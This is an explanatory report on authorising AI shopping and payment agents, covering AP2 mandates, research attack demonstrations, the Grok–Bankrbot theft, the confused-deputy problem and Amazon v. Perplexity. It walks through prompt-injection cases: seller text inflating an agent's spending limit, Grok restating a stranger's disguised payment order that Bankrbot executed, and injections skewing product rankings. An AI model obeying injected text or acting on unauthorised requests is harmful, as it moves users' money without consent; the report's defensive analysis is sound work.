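A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent is allowed to buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the credential provider and the payment processor that the agent is allowed to pay for them. Card networks may check the payment mandate too.

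Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, while a closed mandate authorises one final order at one price. If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within her limits.

The seller signs the final order, and both closed mandates contain its hash, which ties them to the same order. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. A thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it to pay for something else, because the hashes wouldn't match.

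An open mandate has no order to refer to, so AP2 ties it to the agent. The agent signs with a private key, and the open mandate includes the matching public key so that others can check the signatures. Someone who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the private key. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish its task.

A company that checks a mandate returns a signed receipt recording whether the mandate was valid. The receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate, which identifies exactly what the company accepted or refused.

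### Ordering $5,000 of stock

In this fictional example, a merchant wants 200 mugs for her shop and lets her agent spend up to $5,000 by Friday with either of two suppliers, Alder and Birch. She approves two open mandates on the trusted surface.

The checkout mandate names the two suppliers and lists the product codes of their white and blue mugs, with a quantity of 200. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the order to match that quantity exactly, so she can't use this constraint to allow up to 200. If she leaves out the list of products, the agent can buy anything either supplier sells.

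The payment mandate sets a maximum of $5,000 and allows payments only to the same suppliers and only from her business debit card. It also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't spend the money on a different task. Both mandates expire on Friday evening, but before then the agent could schedule a payment for the following week, so she also makes Friday the last permitted payment date.

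On Wednesday, the agent finds 120 white mugs and 80 blue ones at Alder for $24 each, including delivery. The total is $4,800, and the purchase goes as follows:

1. Alder signs the order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent's software creates the closed checkout and payment mandates, adds the hash of the order to both and signs them with the agent's key.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider's code checks the signatures, the payee, the card, the date and the amount, then issues a payment token for this order.
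4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to Alder, whose code checks the products, the quantity and the hash.
5. Alder's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
6. Alder and the processor send the agent their receipts.

Suppose that Alder has no mugs and Birch charges $24 each plus $250 for delivery. The total is $5,050, and the credential provider refuses to issue a token. The agent might write $5,000 in the payment mandate instead. The credential provider sees only the hash of the order, so it might not notice the false amount. But Birch would receive a token for $50 less than its price and could refuse the sale.

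The merchant might prefer to buy 100 mugs from each supplier. AP2's rule for product lists doesn't support splitting one open checkout mandate across several orders, so she would need separate mandates for each supplier. If she allowed $2,500 for each and Birch charged $2,600, the agent couldn't cover the extra $100 with money left over from Alder's share.

Ordinary code also needs a defined unit for each amount, and AP2's text is inconsistent about units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a payment in whole cents, so $5,000 is written as "500000", but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't specify whether the limit on total spending over several payments is in dollars or cents. Two companies could therefore interpret the same limit differently by a factor of 100.

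### Using the same mandate twice

Suppose Alder's order goes through on Wednesday. On Thursday, a misleading message convinces the agent that the order failed, and it tries to buy another 200 mugs from Birch for $4,800. It creates new closed mandates from the same open ones. Birch has no record of Alder's sale, the signatures are valid, and the second order is within every limit the merchant set.

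AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Deterministic code on the agent's side should enforce this by refusing to sign. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject the second attempt, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent's code fails and the credential provider doesn't check for repeats, the merchant spends $9,600 under a $5,000 limit.

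This is probably the weakest part of the design, because the only mandatory safeguard is in the software of the party AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The safeguard can also block a legitimate purchase. If Alder refuses the order but its receipt never arrives, the agent is not allowed to try Birch, and the merchant could have no mugs by Friday.

Two constraints intended for repeat purchases may protect her better. One limits how often the agent can use a mandate, and the other limits its total spending. AP2 requires a record of earlier payments to evaluate them, and a company that can't evaluate a constraint must refuse the mandate. With a total budget of $5,000, the credential provider would therefore have to notice that the agent had already spent $4,800. This is an inference from the specification, which doesn't suggest using the constraints this way.

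Even then, two simultaneous requests could both appear to fit the budget. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the money first, as do Zhou and Zhang.

### When every check passes and the purchase is still bad

Suppose Birch sells the same mugs for $18 each, including delivery. The order would cost $3,600 there, but text on Alder's product page leads the agent to pay Alder $4,800. The merchant overpays by $1,200, even though every signature is valid and the agent stayed within her limits.

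AP2's documentation doesn't claim that the protocol prevents this, only that its constraints cap the loss even when the agent makes a poor choice. The cap is useful because a deceived agent with unrestricted use of her card could spend far more than $5,000. But the signatures can't show that the agent compared prices properly or that nobody misled it.

The merchant also has reason to hide her limit from suppliers, just as she would hide her highest acceptable fee from lenders. AP2 helps by sending the payment mandate to the credential provider and payment processor, while the seller gets the checkout mandate. The agent can also hide Birch's name from Alder. But a supplier that processes its own payments could learn the limit from the payment mandate. By then it would have signed its price for this order, but it could use the limit in the next negotiation.

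### Tests of replay and single use

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied what happens when someone resubmits a valid mandate or uses it for the wrong purchase. They published *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* in February 2026, before version 0.2 of the protocol.

They simulated a basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times, and compared it with one that made two further checks. The first check compared a hash of the task, agent, seller and permitted action with the hash in the mandate. The second recorded each mandate's single-use number and refused it if it appeared again.

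The basic verifier stopped none of the attacks, and the full one stopped them all without rejecting any legitimate requests. These figures are weak evidence about real attackers, because the basic verifier had no defence against the attacks in the test and the full one had a defence designed for each. The finding that neither check was enough alone is more informative. The single-use number stopped repeats of the same purchase but not the use of a mandate elsewhere, while the hash stopped use elsewhere but not repeats.

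The full verifier was also fast, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. Most of that time went on signatures, which AP2 requires anyway.

Version 0.2's hash of the order now covers much of what the first check covers. But AP2 still doesn't require companies other than the agent's to keep a record of used mandates, so the second check remains relevant.

A record for open mandates would need more storage than the tests used. At 10,000 requests a second, a ten-second test used about 12 megabytes, or roughly 120 bytes per request. The merchant's mandate may be valid for days, and the record has to be kept that long. At the same rate, five days of requests would produce about 4.3 billion entries, or around 520 gigabytes. A large payment company could afford that much storage, so cost is a poor reason for leaving the check optional.

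Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't help if someone manipulates an agent into making an unwanted purchase with a valid mandate.

### Tests of what happens before signing

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and scores each for its severity and for how much using AI agents would worsen it. Eight threats received a "high" rating in at least one system configuration.

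One person assigned the original scores. Eight other experts then independently rated a sample of the threats, and their ratings fell in the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This agreement suggests the scoring method is consistent, but it doesn't show how likely the attacks are. The scores also assume that a company has added no defences of its own.

The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. They demonstrated five attacks that together covered the eight threats rated high.

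In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera for $50 or less. A dishonest seller's terms led the agent to request authority to spend up to $80, with no restriction on who received the money. The consent screen described the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout. The user approved the request, and the seller charged $80. The attack also depended on a faulty update to the agent's instructions, which had weakened an internal check for such changes.

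This attack is more serious than an overpriced order because it raises the maximum that is supposed to limit the loss. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the consent screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on payees and reject an amount above the user's limit. The screen can reliably reject such an amount only if it gets the user's original limit without relying on the agent. For example, a merchant could type "$5,000" into the screen herself.

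Another demonstration made an agent fall back to version 0.1, which lacked the newer protections against reuse. A third demonstration involved the risk information that companies use to decide whether a payment needs extra checks. Under the specification, the trusted surface collects this information, but Google's sample code let the shopping agent fill it in, so a fraudster's agent could supply the information used to assess its own payment.

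The catalogue also includes marketplaces that hide the real seller. If Birch were a marketplace, the merchant's mandate would name Birch, but a business she had never heard of might set the price and send the mugs.

In an earlier study, which Aviv and colleagues summarise, Debi and colleagues used prompt injection against an AP2-style shopping agent. The attacks changed the agent's product rankings and exposed user data despite the signed mandates.

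Together, these tests are strong evidence that companies need to protect the steps before signing as well as the signature. They don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a commercial service, because the researchers attacked systems they had built themselves.

### Handing the task to another agent, and settling disputes

Version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Suppose the merchant's assistant delegates the mug purchase to a specialist buying agent. The specialist can search for the mugs, but it can't sign the purchase with its own key because the open mandates contain the assistant's public key. If the assistant shared its private key, nobody could tell which agent had signed. The merchant would have to approve new mandates for the specialist. A loan orchestrator that gave tasks to several helpers would face the same problem.

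AP2 also leaves out procedures for resolving disputes. It defines how to verify that the mandates and receipts belong together, but not how long companies must keep them, how to obtain them or who bears a loss. The records still improve on Synapse's single ledger, because several parties can each keep signed copies.

But the evidence might not help the merchant who overpaid for mugs. The records would show that she allowed up to $5,000 and that Alder charged $4,800. They wouldn't include the text that misled her agent unless someone had stored it separately. According to AP2's documentation, card networks are expected to use the signed mandate to decide disputes. A network that looked only at the mandate would probably side with Alder.

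### What a loan would need

AP2's published constraints can limit the seller, the goods, the payment method, the amount and the timing, but not the terms of a loan.

A user can prevent an agent from paying with credit by permitting only a debit card. If she allows a pay-later loan as a payment method, AP2 has no published constraint for limiting the loan's interest rate or instalments, and the lender still has to do its own underwriting.

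AP2 lets other organisations define new constraints if they specify a unique name, a data format and a way to test each one. It also allows new kinds of mandate for uses other than payments. The constraints below show what a merchant might need for the invented $20,000 loan, in which lender A charges $2,400 and lender B charges $2,000. They are not part of AP2.

| Illustrative constraint | How code could test it | What could go wrong |
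|---|---|---|
| Repay no more than $22,200 in total | Lender B's $22,000 passes and lender A's $22,400 fails | The total could leave out late fees and default charges |
| Borrow only from lenders A and B | Compare the lender of record with the permitted names | The offer could show a brand name instead of the lender of record |
| Give no personal guarantee | Check a yes-or-no field in the signed offer | The contract could contradict the field |

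A company must refuse a mandate if it doesn't recognise one of the constraints. A lender whose software doesn't support "no personal guarantee" would therefore have to refuse the mandate instead of ignoring that constraint. But the mandate would be useless until lenders had agreed on definitions for the constraints.

Deciding who checks the mandate would be harder. In the mug order, the credential provider checks the payment limits before Alder can take any money. If a lender took over AP2's seller role, it would check the mandate for a loan it hoped to profit from. It could accept a mandate that forbids a personal guarantee and then send a contract that includes one. The signed mandate might help the merchant challenge the contract later, but AP2 has no role for an independent company to read the contract first.

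Until lenders and merchants solve this, an agent could collect offers and the owner could approve the final one herself, much as a user who is present does under AP2. The lender would sign the exact offer, the owner would see it on a screen that no language model controls, and the hash would show which offer she accepted.

### The FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent and adoption

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops standards for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to AP2's website, two FIDO working groups will continue developing the standard, one on authenticating agents and the other on payments. This should give other companies more influence over a protocol that has so far been Google's project.

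Mastercard has a related specification, called Verifiable Intent, for recording what a person has authorised an agent to buy. AP2 uses the same words in one of its principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". A company that advertises support for "verifiable intent" could therefore mean Mastercard's specification or just the general idea, so a lender would need to ask which signed records the company can verify.

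There is little public evidence that people are using AP2 for real purchases. AP2's documentation includes sample agents that imitate payment companies, and it places purchases that users fully delegate to agents in "the near future". In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues reported that they had found no complete public deployment, even as a prototype. Companies may be running private trials.

Support for UCP doesn't guarantee support for AP2 either, since UCP treats AP2 as an optional extension that works only if both sides adopt it. A lender that required a signed mandate today would have to turn away most agents, including those that had the merchant's permission.

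## Grok and Bankr: one company's AI output taken as a payment order by another

If an agent's order comes without a signed mandate, the company receiving it needs another way to decide whether it is genuine. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, runs a payment bot called Bankrbot that carries out instructions people post on the social network X. Bankr relied on the identity of the posting account to decide whether an order was genuine. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot acted on a post by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, and sent a stranger tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

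### Three decisions behind one transfer

Bankr creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. Grok's account got one in 2025. In BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder says that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. Bankr's bot could therefore treat a post from Grok's account as an order to pay.

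Bankr gave wider powers to any wallet holding a membership token, which is an NFT, a unique digital item that people can send to each other's wallets. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker sent one to Grok's wallet, which unlocked the wallet's full transfer tools. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) instead says that the attacker found the token already there. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger expanded the wallet's permissions by sending it a token that nobody had to accept.

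xAI had decided to let Grok answer strangers in public, and a reply could contain a stranger's words. The attacker disguised a payment instruction, and Grok restated it in plain English in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. This was a prompt injection that crossed from one company's system to another's.

Bankr had also decided to accept a post's author as sufficient proof of authority. Because Grok's account had published the reply, Bankrbot treated it as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, to the attacker.

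### How good the evidence is

The transfer is the most certain fact, because it is recorded on Base, a public blockchain. Its dollar value depends on the price of DRB at the time. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in one place and nearly $174,000 in another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000, but the database compiles press reports, so its figure isn't independent confirmation.

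The account of how the attacker manipulated Grok comes from press reports and posts by other X users. The original post has disappeared, and CryptoSlate could not review it.

The attacker quickly sold the tokens. Bankr's founder, who calls himself 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that he would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. At the reported values, that 20% would be worth $30,000 to $40,000. But according to a news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which cites the ledger, Grok's wallet got everything back in two other currencies. The price of DRB crashed and recovered in between, so the two claims may be based on different values for the stolen tokens.

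CryptoSlate says the attacker reportedly kept some of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the incident outright theft and says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

Bankr also says it doesn't hold the keys to Grok's wallet. This may be technically correct, but Bankr's software made the payment although the wallet's owner had done nothing except, supposedly, post on X.

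### Bankr had seen this before

ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on 7 March 2025 an X user asked Grok to name a new token for Bankrbot to create. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot issued the token. Users then got the two bots to create 16 more.

Grok's wallet did not at first qualify to create tokens because Bankr required an account to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that someone from the Bankrbot community sent them to the wallet. An outsider had therefore widened the wallet's permissions with a gift more than a year before the theft.

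DRB's total market value passed $30 million, and Grok's wallet earned a share of the trading fees. In a post that BlockTempo (2025) quotes, 0xDeployer explained that anyone could claim these fees on Grok's behalf and have them sent to its wallet. Someone did so, and according to Bankless, a user then manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ETH (another cryptocurrency) of those fees.

Bankr responded by stopping its bot from answering Grok. "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet," the founder told The Block. The wallet kept collecting fees, which totaled more than half a million dollars by the time of that article. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, evidently overlooks the stolen fees, since it classes the episode as only a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm was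 reported.

According to 0xDeployer, Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out the block on Grok. He is the only source for this explanation, although The Block's article confirms that the block existed in 2025. A routine test could have caught the omission by sending a payment order from Grok's account and checking that the new version refused it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. A program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none, because it can't tell whose authority a request depends on. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

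Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would write notes for finding errors. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for his notes. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

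The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using.

| At Tymshare | On X |
|---|---|
| The customer named the billing file | The attacker wrote the payment instruction |
| The compiler passed the name on | Grok repeated the instruction |
| The compiler could write in its directory | Grok's account could command its wallet |
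| The operating system checked the compiler's permission | Bankrbot checked who had posted |
| Tymshare lost its billing records | The wallet lost 3 billion DRB |

In this comparison, Grok is the deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the failure more broadly, as an agent acting on an unauthorised request, which also fits Bankrbot. The paper adds that language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority.

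Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, Grok could restate a stranger's text without financial risk until Bankr attached a wallet to its account, which made this dangerous without xAI having to change anything. Tymshare controlled both the compiler and its permissions, whereas xAI controlled Grok and Bankr controlled its access to the wallet.

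Hardy's solution is a "capability", a digital pass that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The customer would have had to supply a pass for any file he wanted the compiler to write to, and he had none for the billing file. Bankr could require a pass for the wallet with each payment request. Grok might still repeat an attacker's words, but the attacker would have no pass to include. The safeguard would fail if software automatically attached the pass to everything Grok posted, which is roughly how Bankr used the account's name.

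*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why AI agents make the problem harder than it was at Tymshare. A language model's decisions vary with how its input is worded, authority passes through several people and systems, and the attack can be hidden in an ordinary document. In the paper's example, an orchestrator that is only allowed to read invoices finds a payment request in one and hands it to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays.

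### Who could have stopped it

xAI could have prevented Grok from publishing text that looks like a command to another program. That is hard to do reliably, because Grok would have to recognise commands for every bot on X. xAI also had some reason to think that Grok's posts couldn't move money, since Bankr had publicly cut the connection in 2025. On the other hand, the earlier incident was public knowledge, and someone with access to Grok's X account could have used it to log in to the wallet and move the tokens somewhere safer. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto quote Bankr's founder but nobody from xAI, so it isn't clear whether the company was paying any attention to the wallet.

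Bankr could have stopped the transfer by preventing gifts from changing a wallet's permissions, or by requiring more evidence than a post. It is fairly reasonable to assume that a human user's post expresses what the account's owner wants, unless someone has stolen the login, but Bankr had already found that this assumption was false for Grok. Bankr probably knew more about the danger than xAI did, and it had a much easier fix, so it seems mostly responsible.

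### What changed afterwards

Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed out optional settings that let owners restrict their API keys (credentials that other software uses to send orders) or switch off orders from X replies. BeInCrypto presents these settings as new, while CryptoSlate says they were already available. The order arrived as a reply on X, so restricting API keys would not have stopped it. Switching off orders from replies would have, but someone responsible for Grok's wallet would have had to change the setting.

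On 19 May, about two weeks after the theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse the losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports two incompatible explanations. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. If he is right, the new block had not solved the problem. But one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of a login to his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way and so had not needed to deceive either bot.

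### Would the usual remedies have worked?

A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the transfer in May as long as the attacker's address wasn't on it. The check depends only on where the money is going, so it works however the agent was persuaded. The list is off by default, but Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* says that owners can turn it on and that it includes a cooldown period, which presumably delays changes. An empty list would not have inconvenienced xAI if it had no plans to spend the tokens, but an ordinary user would find it annoying to wait before paying someone new.

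Amount limits would have reduced the loss without anyone having to identify the attacker. Bankr now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At that rate, the attacker would have needed 300 days to steal $150,000. Bankr doesn't say when it introduced these defaults. Since the transfer went through, they either came later or did not apply to Grok's wallet.

A limit can also stop an agent's own mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent about 52 million tokens, valued by its operator at about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320 worth of cryptocurrency. A $500 limit would have blocked the transfer while still allowing the amount he requested.

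Requiring a person to confirm the payment would have worked only if Bankr sent the request somewhere Grok couldn't answer it. If Bankrbot had replied on X with "Are you sure?", the attacker could have tried to get Grok to post "yes". A request on a separate screen would have gone unanswered if nobody at xAI was watching the wallet, and Bankr could have cancelled the payment after a day. That is a safe result for an abandoned wallet, but confirming payments on a separate screen would remove much of the convenience that attracts people to a bot that takes orders on X.

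If Bankr had required the owner to accept new permissions, the membership token would not have expanded the wallet's powers when it arrived. That requirement would probably have stopped the theft if BeInCrypto's account of the gift is correct, but it would not have protected a wallet that already had permission to make large transfers. The acceptance would also have to happen outside X, for the same reason as the confirmation.

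Bankr's remedy of blocking Grok deals with one known source of bad orders, but not with other companies' chatbots that also repeat strangers' text. Hardy considered a similar fix for the compiler, making it refuse the name of the billing file, but rejected it because the directory contained other sensitive files.

### How far this applies to a lender

A lender would face a similar problem if text in a supplier's invoice led a platform's agent to apply for $20,000 in the merchant's name. Checking that the application came from the platform would not reveal that the invoice text had prompted it.

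The lender has more opportunities than Bankrbot did to catch the error. It has to decide whether to approve an application, and a Stripe Capital loan, for example, takes days to arrange. Bankrbot's transfer was final once it reached the ledger, unless the recipient chose to send the money back. A lender is also risking its own money, whereas Bankrbot was spending someone else's. The platform and the lender usually have a contract, which can specify what proof of consent the agent must provide. xAI and Bankr have not announced any such agreement.

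An outsider would also gain little by tricking an agent into applying for a loan, because the lender normally pays the money into the merchant's own bank account, although the merchant could still owe a $2,000 fee. The outsider would gain much more by getting the agent to change the payout account. A request to change that account is therefore closer to the order that Bankrbot obeyed than a loan application is. The lender should confirm the request with the merchant, using contact details it had before the request arrived.

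## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs

Bankr treated a post from Grok's account as proof that the account's owner wanted to pay. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the account holders really had asked the agent to shop for them. The companies disagree about whether the account holders' permission was enough when Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

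Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet's optional AI assistant can find a product on Amazon and order it through the customer's account.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, explained how Comet works in a court brief supporting Perplexity. Comet's browser runs on the customer's computer and is the only part that contacts Amazon. The assistant runs inside the browser and takes instructions from Perplexity's servers. If a customer asks for a kettle, the browser loads Amazon's page and the assistant sends a screenshot to those servers. They reply with an instruction, such as adding the kettle to the cart, and the browser sends that request to Amazon.

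Amazon recognises the customer by a cookie, a code it gives her browser when she logs in, which the browser sends back with each later request. The cookie identifies her account but not who is choosing what to click. According to the brief, Comet stores her password only on her computer and never sends it to Perplexity, although a screenshot of her order history could still give Perplexity private information.

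### What each company argued

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

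Amazon argues in its complaint that agents create risks for customers because they can act inside private accounts, so it needs to know which visitors are agents (quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork). It compares Perplexity to a burglar whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In a letter sent four days before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) also objected to an earlier Perplexity service that had placed customers' orders through accounts Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult.

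Perplexity answered that none of its computers had ever accessed Amazon's, and that the customer was responsible for what the assistant did at her direction. In its appeal brief, the company warned that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The first argument depends on how Comet is built, and would not apply to an agent that visits websites from its maker's servers.

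### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if one side is likely to win. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found a customer's permission did not amount to Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which an appeals court held another company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. A case summary on the legal website Mondaq takes her ruling to mean that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access regardless of what its users want.

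The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused the order a week later, and it never took effect. On 4 August, the court cancelled it.

The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges applied those words. They found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the customer, rather than Perplexity, used the assistant to gain access. The assistant, as "a tool, not a person", could not itself break this law.

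The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, because if Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers illegally, customers might have committed a crime by helping it.

The court did not rule that the customer's permission is enough. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, it never decided whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, because it had already found that Perplexity did not access the computers. The judges also left open claims under other laws, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

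A platform can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an appeal in 2022 over its right to collect public information from LinkedIn. But according to Ropes & Gray, a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### The case since August

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its decision. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

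On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, so it might not protect the mobile version if that version works differently.

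Amazon has blocked Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September. Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine (a computer simulated by software), according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. If Meta hosts that machine, its servers contact Amazon directly, which would make Meta's position under the CFAA weaker than Perplexity's. But Amazon's message to Muse users cites its Conditions of Use, not the CFAA. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* notes that this contract binds the shopper, although all of Amazon's complaints are about Meta.

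### Should a website be able to refuse agents?

The Ninth Circuit said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that a veto over browsing tools would also weaken competition. It pointed out that anyone can read most of Amazon's product pages without logging in. This public access is a good reason to let agents compare prices, but a weaker reason to let them act inside an account.

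Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages, and it has its own shopping assistant. A lending platform could have a similar motive. In the invented example, the platform would lose $400 in commission if the merchant's agent found the cheaper loan.

The security argument is also serious. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon said website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). A platform that can't tell an agent from a thief using the same login must either block both or admit both. If money goes missing, the customer will probably complain to the platform first. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, added that the August ruling leaves it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according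 to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than a general veto. Identification would help a platform investigate fraud without letting the platform choose which offers the merchant sees. Amazon's own Buy for Me agent, which shops on other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so a rule requiring identification would protect choice only if it also limited the platform's reasons for blocking. Competition may provide some protection, since Shopify has said Muse will be able to complete purchases through its platform.

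### The merchant's permission and the platform's

A merchant can authorise her own agent to compare loans on a platform, read her offers and apply in her name, but not to use the platform's systems in ways the platform forbids. If the terms ban automated logins, the agent could put her in breach of contract even if it follows her instructions perfectly.

The platform might give agents an official connection for retrieving offers, but that wouldn't prove that this merchant had asked this agent to borrow $20,000. The lender also has to agree to deal with an agent. Stripe, for example, accepts applications for Capital loans only from one of the business's owners.

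If the merchant's agent works like Comet, the August ruling suggests that the merchant, not the agent's maker, is accessing the platform. That makes a hacking claim against the maker unlikely to succeed, but it raises the question of whether the merchant could be liable. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could sue the users instead.

The comparison with shopping is uncertain. A merchant's account contains her customers' names and purchases, which she may have no right to show to an outside AI company. She also has more to lose than a shopper, because a platform that closes her account may stop her card payments as well as her access to loans. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "access" in a hacking law, so its interpretation doesn't settle who has accepted a loan when an agent clicks the button.

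### When an agent's act binds its user

The law of agency determines what a human agent is authorized to do. If a merchant tells her bookkeeper to accept a loan with a fee of up to $2,000, he has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes she wants, based on what she has told him. Accepting a $2,400 fee is outside that authority.

She may still have to pay because of apparent authority, which arises when something she said or did leads the lender to reasonably believe that the bookkeeper may act for her. If she told the lender that he handles all her borrowing, a limit she mentioned only to him probably won't protect her. The bookkeeper's own claim to have authority would not be enough.

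The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, takes the view that a computer program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person. It treats the program as an instrument of its user, who bears the consequences if it malfunctions. The Ninth Circuit described Comet's assistant in much the same way. That description helped Perplexity, but it could hurt a merchant. If she, rather than her software, is considered to have entered the website, a lender will argue that she also accepted the loan.

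A court could instead apply the rules on human agents by analogy. The difference matters when a program logs in as the merchant and the lender has heard nothing else from her. If the program is a tool, its acceptance of an offer counts as hers. Under the agency rules, the lender would have to show that something she did made the program's authority believable. The lender would say that giving the program her login was enough, and she would reply that she did so only to let it compare offers. US law has not settled the question.

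A human agent who exceeds his authority can also be personally liable to the lender, but software has no money, so the merchant, the lender or the company that supplied the AI agent has to bear the loss.

### What the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act adds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

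A merchant therefore can't escape a loan merely by showing that she never saw the offer. But section 14 doesn't make her responsible for everything a program does in her name. Under section 9, the lender has to show that the acceptance was her act, for example by proving that it used a reliable login procedure. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

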